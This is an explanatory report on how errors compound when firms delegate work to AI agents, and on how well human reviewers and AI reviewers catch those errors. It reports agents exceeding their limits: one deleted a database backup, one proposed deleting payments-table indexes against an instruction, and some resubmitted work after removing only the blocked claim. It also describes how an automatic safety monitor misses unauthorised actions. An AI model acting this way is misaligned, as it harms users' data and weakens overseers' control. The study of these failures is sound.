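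The DELEGATE-52 test covers 52 professional fields, from accounting and programming to crystallography and music notation. It has 310 work environments, each with a real document, five to ten possible edits and some related files that the model doesn't need. Microsoft researchers put 19 models through ten round trips, each made up of an edit and a request to undo it, for a total of 20 interactions. After every round trip, software compared the document with the original and gave it a score out of 100. In a recipe, for example, changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 grams can lower the score by many points.

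Each interaction starts a new session in which the model sees only the instruction and the current files, so an error can reach a later edit only through those files. This makes the experiment a good test of errors in stored records, such as the bank details that the invoice agent overwrites in March and uses again in April.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | After 20 if the rate of loss were constant |
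|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72.2 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55.0 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 39.4 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 41.1 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | less than 0.1 |

The three best models lost 25% of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about half. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it still scores at least 98 after 20 interactions. Seventeen of the 19 models met this standard in Python programming, the only field in which most models did. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro met it in only 11 of the 52 fields.

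A model could get a perfect score by leaving the document unchanged, so the researchers had an AI judge examine 12,409 editing steps. The model had carried out at least part of the instruction in 94% of them, but only part in about one step in six. Partial edits are probably easier to undo, so the scores may be slightly too high.

### Why the loss slowed down

GPT 5.4 kept 94.3% of the content in the first round trip. At that rate, its score after ten round trips would have been $0.943^{10}$, or 55.6%, but it was 71.5%. The model lost 5.7 points in the first round trip and only 0.6 in the last. The other models in the table also scored higher than a constant rate of loss would predict.

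This comparison does not test the product formula directly, because a similarity score is not a probability of success. An average score of 94.3 could mean that every document lost about 6% of its content, or that most documents stayed intact and a few lost nearly everything. The product formula gives the chance that nothing has gone wrong, which can only fall as a job gets longer, but a similarity score can rise again if a later edit restores lost content.

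A fairer test is to count the documents that have at least one critical failure, meaning a loss of 10 points or more in a single round trip. With GPT 5.4, 13.9% of documents had one in the first round trip. If that risk had stayed the same, about 78% would have had one by the tenth, but the actual figure was 55.2%. Among documents with no earlier critical failure, the risk had fallen to about 4% by the last round trip.

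Part of the explanation is probably that some documents are much easier than others. Suppose that half of all documents never suffer a critical failure, while the other half have a 28% risk in every round trip. The average risk among documents that have not yet failed starts at 14% and falls as the vulnerable ones fail, even though the risk to each document stays the same. After ten round trips, 48% of all documents have had a critical failure, which is fairly close to the observed figure.

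The experiment's design also helps explain why the loss slows down. Most work environments have fewer than ten edits, so the later round trips repeat earlier ones. In a separate test, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 repeat a single edit ten times, and its final score was 87.1, compared with 66.9 when it worked through different edits. They expect scores would have fallen further if every edit had been new. If a firm's agent does a wide variety of work, the loss may therefore slow down less than it did here.

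Self-repair seems to explain little. The drops in score for GPT 5.4's documents added up to an average of 32.7 points, while the final score was 28.5 points below the starting score, which suggests that later edits recovered only about four points. A model that starts a new session and never sees the original has little chance of noticing that something is missing.

### A few large failures

The most useful finding for a business is that the damage is spread unevenly. Critical failures caused 81% of GPT 5.4's total loss and 97% of the weakest model's, with the other models in between. The strong models preserved the document almost perfectly in most round trips but lost a large part of it in one or two. About 45% of GPT 5.4's documents never had a critical failure. The rest lost an average of about 48 points to such failures, so few documents scored close to the overall 71.5.

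Stronger models had critical failures less often, but the failures were no milder. Documents in which Gemini 3.1 Pro had a critical failure lost about 50 points each, slightly more than GPT 5.4's. A firm that switches to a better model can therefore expect fewer critical failures, but each one may do as much damage as before.

Critical failures also explain why a short trial can be misleading. After two interactions, GPT 5 scored 91.5 and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 91.1. GPT 5 had also had slightly fewer critical failures. But by the sixth interaction, 42% of GPT 5's documents had had at least one, compared with 34% of Kimi's, and GPT 5's final score was 48.3 to Kimi's 64.1. A firm that compared the two models after only two interactions would have had no reason to choose Kimi.

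The type of damage also changed as models improved. Missing content accounted for more than 70% of the weakest models' loss, but only about a quarter of the loss for the two Claude models. The rest was content that was still there but wrong. The better models' errors are therefore more likely to go unnoticed. An accountant may well notice that a ledger has shrunk from 400 entries to 300, but a ledger that still has 400 entries, 100 of them wrong, looks normal.

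### Larger files, irrelevant files and tools

The researchers also varied the test conditions, and the table gives GPT 5.4's scores. The two tests of document size used five fields and no irrelevant files, so their scores are not directly comparable with those in the first three rows.

| Condition | After 2 interactions | After 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| Without the irrelevant files | 94.7 | 77.8 |
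| With basic tools | 89.2 | 68.3 |
| Document of about 1,000 tokens | 97.3 | 91.4 |
| Document of about 10,000 tokens | 90.1 | 59.9 |

Removing the irrelevant files made almost no difference at first but improved results by more than six points by the end. In the accounting example, these files included a list of account names and the organisation's expenses policy, which an office system might well retrieve along with the ledger.

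For each additional 1,000 tokens in the document, GPT 5.4's score fell by about 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 after 20. Laban and colleagues say that document size and interaction length compound "multiplicatively". That overstates the result, because 20 interactions is ten times as many as two, and even losses that simply added up would have reached 7 points. If the invoice firm lets its agent edit supplier records, it should still give the agent one record at a time rather than the whole supplier file.

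Surprisingly, all four models tested did worse when given basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code, by an average of six points at the end. They called tools about 8 to 12 times per task and processed two to five times as much text. They still rewrote many files by hand. GPT 5.4 used code for 45% of its edits and GPT 4.1 for only 10%. Tools would help most with jobs that a short program could do alone, such as sorting a spreadsheet, but the test leaves those out.

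In a longer version of the test, with 100 interactions, GPT 5.4's score fell to 58.7 and was still falling. If the rate of loss from the first few steps had stayed constant, about 5% would have been left. This is the clearest sign that extrapolating from early losses can be far too pessimistic, although these runs repeated the same edits many times.

### Microsoft's caveats

After the paper attracted attention, Microsoft published *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and diagnostic tool, and cautions against treating the scores as a measure of overall ability, task success or results for users. The experiment used simpler tools than commercial products, which can reduce the damage with repeated checks, specialised software and human oversight.

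The caveat about tools is reasonable, since an accounts department wouldn't have a model rewrite the whole ledger 20 times without checking it. But Microsoft sells AI products for office work, and the note gives no measurements of how much better such products do. It supports building checks around a model but doesn't show that existing checks are good enough.

The scores also go out of date quickly. The November 2024 version of GPT 4o scored 14.7, and GPT 5.4, from March 2026, scored 71.5. Models released since then may well do better, so 71.5 is not a reliable estimate of how a firm's own agent will perform. The uneven pattern of damage may last longer, because critical failures caused most of the loss in all 19 models, from the weakest to the strongest.

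### Ord's half-life and its revision

DELEGATE-52 measures damage to a document, but many jobs either succeed or fail as a whole. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple model for these. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, analysed METR's results on research and engineering tasks and found that a constant risk of failure fitted them well. For each minute that a task would take a person, the agent has the same chance of failing. If the agent succeeds half the time on tasks of length $h$, its success rate on tasks of length $t$ is

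$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. This is the product formula with minutes in place of steps. Forethought's edition of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* explains the decline by treating a task as a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt.

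Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts that the risk per minute probably falls as tasks get longer. *The Half-Life Tax*, an interactive model on a personal website, attributes this result to a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton, who used a more flexible curve with one extra parameter, $\kappa$:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}}.$$

With $\kappa = 1$, this is Ord's original formula. When $\kappa$ is smaller, more of the failures happen in the early minutes. According to *The Half-Life Tax*, Hamilton's estimates of $\kappa$ are roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people. The estimates do not depend on model size.

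The difference matters most for very short and very long tasks. The following figures illustrate this for a hypothetical agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks.

| Time the task would take a person | Success at a constant risk | Success with $\kappa = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| 15 minutes | 84.1% | 76.9% |
| 1 hour | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 4 hours | 6.3% | 16.1% |

Businesses mostly delegate short tasks in large numbers, and the revised model predicts more failures on short tasks than the constant-risk model does. If an invoice takes a person a minute to handle, the constant-risk model predicts 11 failures in 1,000 and the revised model predicts 39. METR estimates that GPT-5 succeeds 50% of the time on tasks that take a person 137 minutes and 80% of the time on tasks that take 25 minutes. This fits the revised model, because at a constant risk GPT-5 should have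 reached 80% on tasks of about 44 minutes. The evidence is weak, though, because METR reads both figures off a single fitted curve.

These curves compare tasks of different lengths, so they do not show that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it has worked for ten minutes without failing. As with the documents, the risk could appear to decline only because some tasks are easy throughout and others are hard from the start.

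Whether firms should split long jobs depends partly on why the risk falls. With $\kappa = 0.7$, one agent has a 16% chance of completing the four-hour job. If four new agents each do an hour of it, and each has an independent 50% chance, the job succeeds only 6% of the time. Splitting the job loses the benefit of an agent settling into its work, if that is why the risk falls. If the risk falls because some jobs are easy throughout, the parts of an easy job are easy too, and splitting it doesn't reduce the chance of success. Splitting also lets firms check the work between parts, which could easily outweigh any loss.

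### Sudden drops in long sessions

Some agents deteriorate faster than the product formula predicts. Wang and colleagues, whose examples of failed database and website tasks appeared earlier, lengthened tasks by inserting extra steps or combining several tasks into one. They then tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on more than 700 tasks. Success rates stayed fairly stable or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply once tasks passed a certain length. The drop came very early for website tasks and later for database and operating system tasks.

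A constant error rate cannot produce such a drop. Suppose, for example, that an agent completes 80% of jobs with three parts but only 20% of jobs with five. Its success rate would be about 93% on each of the first three parts but would average only 50% on the last two. Either accuracy falls during the job, or the longer jobs contain harder parts. Wang and colleagues tried to limit the second possibility by keeping all the shorter tasks in each longer set, although the added tasks might still be harder.

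They blame two kinds of failure in particular. One is a planning error, in which the agent chooses the wrong action or puts steps in the wrong order. Such errors often come early, and later steps depend on them. The agent that deleted a database backup before the transfer had finished made a planning error.

The other kind of failure is forgetting an early instruction. A user told one agent never to touch the payments section of a database. Much later, during a clean-up, the agent proposed deleting part of the index for the payments tables, even though the instruction was still in the text available to it. A firm that puts its spending limit in the first line of the instructions takes the same risk.

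An AI judge labelled the causes of failure, and the researchers checked its labels against a person's on only 40 failed runs. The judge agreed well with that person, but two human experts agreed less well with each other. The sharp drop in success is better established than its causes, because measuring it did not require these labels.

Agents can also build on their own mistakes or repeat them. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that did not exclude deleted records from an intermediate database table, which inflated the results of every later analysis that used the table. Another agent repeated a failed click on a web page over several steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that, more generally, models were more likely to make a mistake when the text in front of them already contained their own mistakes. Making the model larger did not remove this effect, but letting it reason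 before answering reduced it. If the invoice agent processes 50 invoices in one session and gets the third one wrong, it will still have that wrong answer in front of it as it processes the remaining 47.

This may partly explain why the loss slowed down in DELEGATE-52 while success collapsed in Wang's tests. Each edit in DELEGATE-52 begins a new session, so the model cannot see its earlier reasoning or failed attempts, whereas an agent in a long session can see all of them. But the two experiments differ in many other ways, so only a test that gave the same jobs to agents with and without their history could confirm this explanation.

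Researchers sometimes assume that errors compound without measuring whether they do. Narasimhan (2026), in *Less Is More*, compared three ways of having a model search program code. One model, Qwen 72B, got 58% right when it filled in a fixed form that ordinary software turned into a query, 43% when it wrote the query itself and 25% when it worked as an agent with several tools. He suggests that errors compound over the agent's steps, since four calls that are each 90% accurate all succeed only 66% of the time. But he did not measure accuracy per call. The scoring also differed, because the software compared the agent's written answer with the reference result, but compared query results for the other two methods. The experiment is good evidence for using fixed forms in this kind of work, but weak evidence that compounding caused the agent's low score.

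### Errors passed between agents

When several agents share a job, an error can shrink or grow as it passes between them. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the work of agents answering questions that required several facts. They tested three Qwen models in six arrangements, including a simple chain, a debate, a vote and a mesh. In one version of the test, the same false information went to every agent that received the shared input, and in the other it went to only one agent.

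A factual error in the shared input reduced accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. The same kind of error at a single agent reduced it by only about 2 to 4 points. The shared error did more harm in every arrangement, including the one with a vote, where all the voters started from the same false fact.

How the agents were arranged also made a large difference. With the oldest of the three models, a shared error cut accuracy in the mesh from 38% to 8%, but only from 34% to 28% in an arrangement where agents gave each other feedback. The largest model was the most accurate without planted errors, but its accuracy still fell by 21 to 33 percentage points when the shared input was false, so a better model did not protect against bad source data.

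Yu and colleagues also built a model, REPA, to predict how far an error will spread. For each agent, they separately measure how much an error changes its input and how much its output changes in response, then combine these measurements along the path the work takes. In the simplest case, each agent multiplies the error it receives by $m$, so $n$ agents multiply it by $m^n$. After three agents, an error shrinks to 22% of its original size if each agent passes on 60% of it, and grows by about a third if each amplifies it by 10%. The full model makes this calculation for several types of error at once.

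REPA's predictions of which conditions would spread errors most had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured results, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the agents in between. When the researchers disabled one agent's function, accuracy fell to about 17%. Restoring the original instructions of the one agent REPA identified raised it to about 31%, almost the original 32%. These accuracy figures are low by commercial standards, and another AI model measured the size of the errors. The gap between shared and local errors is large enough to take seriously, but the exact percentages may not apply to invoices.

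Agents can also fail when they hand over a task. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a test of agents with specialised roles in a company, describes agents that passed on a task without the information the next agent needed. In another case, an agent asked for a quality check of some software before creating the branch, or working copy, that the checker needed. The check failed, and the agent did not ask again after creating the branch. In the invoice firm, the reading agent might pass on an amount of 1,450 without the currency.

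### Matching controls to the pattern of errors

Different patterns of error call for different controls, and a control designed for one can be almost useless against another.

| Pattern | Control at the invoice firm |
|---|---|
| Independent slips, such as an occasional misread digit | Repeated readings with a vote, and fixed rules |
| A rare edit that damages much of a record | Compare the record before and after each edit, and restore the old version if too much has changed |
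| A planning error early in the job | Have a person approve the plan before the agent starts |
| An instruction forgotten late in the job | Enforce the limit in the payment software |
| Mistakes repeated within a session | Start a new session from checked records after each invoice |
| A false fact in a shared source | Check the source before any agent uses it |
| Missing information at a handover | Reject a handover unless every required field is complete |

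For stored records, the most promising control is to compare each edited version with the previous one. GPT 5.4's documents lost 32.7 points, 26.4 of them through critical failures. In the best case, where software caught each critical failure and restored the previous version, and the next attempt succeeded, the loss would have been about six points. A check can therefore prevent most of the damage without finding every small error.

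In DELEGATE-52, the software could compare the result with the original document. A business usually wants the document to change, so it has to specify what should stay the same. If the agent moves 50 ledger entries to a different account, the number of entries and the total amount should not change, and the other entries should remain identical. Counting entries will catch deletions, but only comparing their contents will catch entries that the agent altered by mistake.

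Strict comparisons can also block correct work. *Agent Mesh* (2026), which describes a control system for delegated work, reports 12 incidents with that system, including several in which it did this. In one case, a testing program left behind an empty file, and the system could not distinguish it from an unauthorised change by the agent. The four incidents for which the paper counts agent turns each used up between 107 and 943 turns. A rule that stops the invoice agent whenever an unexpected file appears could therefore waste more time than the errors it prevents.

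### What firms could measure

Controlled experiments can show that each pattern exists, but not how common it is in a particular firm's work. Few public records can show that either. The log behind *Agent Mesh* contains 147 incidents, but the paper does not categorise them because the people who diagnosed them would have had to do so afterwards, and the results might have reflected their labelling more than the system's behaviour. The paper relies instead on facts that software recorded at the time.

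The invoice firm could do the same by logging, for every step, the input, the output, the source document, the model version, the position in the session and any later correction. It could then test each assumption separately. To test whether errors are independent, it would compare the error rate after a correct step with the rate after a faulty one, and check whether errors cluster around certain suppliers. To test whether accuracy stays constant, it would compare the same step at different points in a session, such as reading the first invoice and reading the fiftieth. To test how much the agent repairs, it would measure the share of errors that later steps correct before payment.

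At 99% accuracy, the agent makes about 100 errors a month, and about 90 of them come before the last step of an invoice. If errors are independent, about one of those 90 will be followed by another error in the next step. If an error raises the risk of an error in the next step to 10%, about nine will. A month or two of data would be enough to distinguish these two cases, but distinguishing a 2% risk from a 1% risk would take most of a year.

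These figures are illustrative. They assume that somebody finds every error, so the firm should collect the data while clerks still check all of the agent's work.

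## How many errors do human and automated reviewers catch?

The catch rate is the share of errors that a reviewer or an automatic check detects. How well human approval and automatic checks work depends on this rate.

### What a second check adds

Suppose the invoice agent gets 1% of its steps wrong, and a check after each step catches 80% of the errors, which someone then corrects. The error rate per step falls to 0.2%, and the number of faulty invoices per 1,000 falls from about 96 to about 20. If a second check also catches 80% of errors and its misses are independent of the first's, the number falls to about 4. But if the second check misses the same errors as the first, the number stays at about 20.

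Most pairs of checks fall between these extremes. Let $m$ be the share of errors that each check misses, and $\rho$ the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The share of errors that both checks miss is then

$$m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m).$$

| Second check | Errors that get past both | Faulty invoices per 1,000 (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
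| None | 20% | 20 |
| Misses the same errors | 20% | 20 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 12% | 12 |
| Correlation of 0.25 | 8% | 8 |
| Independent | 4% | 4 |

Even a correlation of 0.25 between reviewers' misses doubles the number of faulty invoices that get through, compared with independent checks. A firm therefore needs to know how many errors each reviewer catches and how often reviewers miss the same ones.

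### People checking AI output

A catch rate of 80% would be high for a person. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. The catch rate was 55% when a rating was off by four points, but only 29% when it was off by two. At the invoice firm, a catch rate of 44% would leave about 55 faulty invoices in 1,000.

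The experts also didn't always correct the errors they noticed. They revised the rating in 21% of the cases with a planted error, hardly more than the 17% they revised when the AI was right.

*Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied a task much closer to reading invoices. Its 2,784 participants saw tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports and judged whether a value supposedly extracted by an AI was accurate. The researchers had prepared the values themselves and could compare them with expert-checked answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants corrected fewer wrong values when correcting them took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. If the firm's clerks can approve an invoice with one click but have to fill in a form to reject it, they will probably let more errors through.

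Experiments vary widely in how much automation bias, or over-trust in a machine, they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

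Other experiments found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI's estimate. Across 560 assessments, the AI's advice led them to correct 29 wrong judgements and abandon 38 correct ones, an automation bias rate of about 7%. Time pressure didn't make this bias more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 9.0% of cases, and cadets at West Point, the American military academy, did so in 3.9%.

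These percentages are not directly comparable with the radiologists' results. The 560 pathology assessments include those in which the AI was right, so the experts must have followed the AI in more than 7% of the cases where it was wrong. The pathologists and cadets had also chosen their own answers before they saw the AI's, which may have protected them, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

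Some of the evidence for automation bias may also come from people with little reason to care about the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not find it all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, while five of the nine that did used paid online workers with no stake in the task. A clerk who has to explain a wrong payment to the finance manager may be more careful than an online worker. But the radiologists were also experts, and most of them still followed the wrong suggestions.

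### What approval rates can and can't show

Anthropic reports in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, accepted 93% of the agent's permission requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex.

A high approval rate alone doesn't prove careless review. If only one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests. Suppose 30 of the invoice firm's 1,000 invoices are faulty. A clerk who rejects exactly those 30 approves 97% of the invoices, and so does a clerk who rejects 30 at random, but the second clerk will catch only about one of the faulty ones.

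An approval rate is more useful when the firm also knows how many invoices are faulty. If 96 invoices are faulty and the clerk rejects 30, the clerk caught at most 31% of the faulty ones, even if every rejection was right.

Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. The same users evidently do object to some things, although people may reject a plan only because they have changed their minds. Users can also stop the agent after approving an action, and in Anthropic's study of autonomy, experienced users did so more often.

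An experiment with planted errors gives better evidence than an approval rate. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. During each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. They rejected the dangerous command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic check, an AI model that reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

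The testers and the automatic check tended to miss the same commands. The automatic check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of those. If their misses had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16. Adding the testers to the automatic check would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automatic check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also not working on their own projects and lost nothing if a command did damage, so a programmer protecting a live customer database would probably catch more than 13.6%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

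### More work for the same reviewers

Reviewers may also have less time for each item when AI increases the amount of work to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer wanted AI to double the engineers' output. The study covered 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, there were 2.09 times as many pull requests per active developer as in early 2025.

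The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company moved much of the review to software:

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |

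These figures suggest that reviewers can carefully review only a fairly fixed number of pull requests each month. A reviewer may approve a pull request without comment after reading it closely and finding nothing wrong. But the median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, even as the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public software projects from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active contributors may explain it.

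Quality did not obviously suffer at the company He and colleagues studied. The share of pull requests that the company accepted stayed roughly flat, as did the share that reversed an earlier change. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't show that the reviewers caught as many errors as before. A company reverses a change only after somebody notices a problem, and with less human review, somebody may notice later or not at all. The acceptance rate is even weaker evidence, because the company had changed the review process used to decide what to accept. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The invoice firm would have the same difficulty if it counted only corrected payments, because the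 count could stay flat even if the agent made more errors and the clerks missed them.

### Models that make the same mistakes

AI reviewers don't run out of time, but they may miss the same errors as the model they review. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

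This makes AI judges too lenient. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. After controlling for the models' accuracy, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

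Newer models still tend to make the same errors as each other. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) choose the better of two responses. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

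Hossain and colleagues convert this correlation into an effective number of judges. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, they provide about as much statistical information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For the three leading models, the result is 1.4. Ten smaller configurations, made from five freely available models with two kinds of instructions each, had a correlation of about 0.21 and were worth about 3.5. If two 80% checks at the invoice firm had a correlation of 0.56 between their misses, about 13 faulty invoices would remain instead of 4. The correlation might be different for invoices, though.

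Models' errors also overlap in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters.

Choosing very different models can reduce the overlap in their errors, but it doesn't guarantee better decisions. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of smaller, freely available ones. But the smaller models also made more errors. When five of them joined a group of six leading models, the majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for three leading models alone.

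### Voting compared with raising an alarm

A firm can combine several reviewers by majority vote or by investigating whenever any one of them objects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Even so, at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

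In a test with planted errors, several AI reviewers together found many more than any one of them did alone. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. An AI reviewer may similarly notice a wrong total on an invoice but overlook a missing credit note.

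Litvak did not measure false alarms, which increase with each added check if any one check can stop an invoice. Suppose two automatic checks each independently flag 5% of the 904 sound invoices. One check alone would produce about 45 false alarms a month, and the two together about 88. A clerk would need a little over two hours to review the extra 43, which is worthwhile if the second check catches even one large wrong payment.

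The evidence that the second reviewer has to be a different model is weaker. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had models look for 150 errors planted in programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. One review by the model that had produced the work and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors. Two reviews by the producing model, each in a new session, found 42.7%. But using both models was not significantly better than using the outside model twice, so the advantage may have come from the outside model's ability rather than from the difference between the models. Song also could not verify some of the records for the producing model's reviews.

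### Rules and model checkers together

Fixed rules can catch errors that a language model overlooks, but only errors that someone wrote a rule for. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested how much rules and a model checker each add to the other. In 1,638 trials, six agents wrote summaries and status updates for invented hospital patients. Many trials included a plausible but misleading document, such as a letter that put a collapsed lung on the wrong side.

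| Protection | Trials with a serious error |
|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% |
| Permissions and 11 fixed rules | 16.7% |
| Permissions, rules and a model checker | 13.2% |

The combination removed about a third of the serious errors, far less than the 80% in the invoice example. The effect of the rules alone was uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval included zero. The rules could check whether a cited report existed, was up to date and belonged to the right examination, but not whether a plausible statement in an outside letter was medically correct.

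Reading more carefully would probably not have helped the agents much. They opened the misleading document in 83% of the trials that contained one, and more than half of their wrong statements cited it. They opened it equally often whether or not they went on to make a serious error. Eminovic and colleagues tried a larger model as the checker for two of the agents, but it did not reduce errors further. A forged invoice with a matching forged order would cause the same problem at the invoice firm, because the evidence would support the wrong payment.

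A serious error remained in 24% of the trials with at least one justified block. Some agents removed only the claim that triggered the block and resubmitted the rest. The firm should therefore recheck the whole invoice after each correction, not just the field that failed.

About two-thirds of the blocks were unnecessary. Half of the rules' unnecessary blocks came from a single rule, which rejected any claim about status that nobody had defined a test for. These false alarms did little harm in the experiment because the agents could revise their work and continue. A clerk who had to review each one might soon start to dismiss them.

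Reducing false alarms often means missing more errors. An earlier version of Anthropic's automatic check on Claude's actions had two stages. The first was a quick filter that wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The second examined the flagged actions more carefully. Together, the two stages wrongly flagged only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of the unauthorised ones. The 17% is imprecise because it comes from only 52 real cases.

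In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Similarly, it could treat an instruction to the invoice agent to "clear the backlog" as permission to clear disputed invoices.

### What raises catch rates

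AI reviewers can catch considerably more errors when explicitly told to verify the content. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models on scientific manuscripts containing 145 known errors. This instruction raised their overall detection rate from 12.1% to 22.2%. The change cost almost nothing, but more than three-quarters of the errors still went undetected.

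An AI reviewer may also do better with less information. Anthropic's check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. The check performed worse on unauthorised actions when Anthropic included that material. Anthropic thinks the shorter record is easier to read and makes it harder for the agent to influence the judgement. The invoice firm could likewise give the checking model the scan, the order and the proposed payment, but not the reading agent's explanation of why they match.

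The best evidence for giving human reviewers smaller batches comes from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, who rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automatic check did not get worse. This suggests that a clerk should not approve 200 invoices in a row, but Anthropic doesn't report testing whether breaks or shorter sessions restore the catch rate. A firm can also shorten the batch by asking for fewer approvals.

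Most of the support for showing evidence beside each claim is indirect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. This supports showing clerks the scan next to the extracted amount. But it also reports that explaining an AI's decisions doesn't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong answers. The approval screen should therefore leave out the agent's reasoning, or at least make it less prominent.

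The AI can also withhold its advice when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (2025), a study of clinicians, found that this reduced the harm from wrong advice overall but led to more missed cases. If the invoice agent leaves uncertain fields blank, the screen should mark them clearly, so that a clerk doesn't take the lack of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong.

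Planted errors are a good way to measure catch rates. They might also keep reviewers alert, but neither *EduPanel* nor Anthropic tested this.

### A test the firm could run

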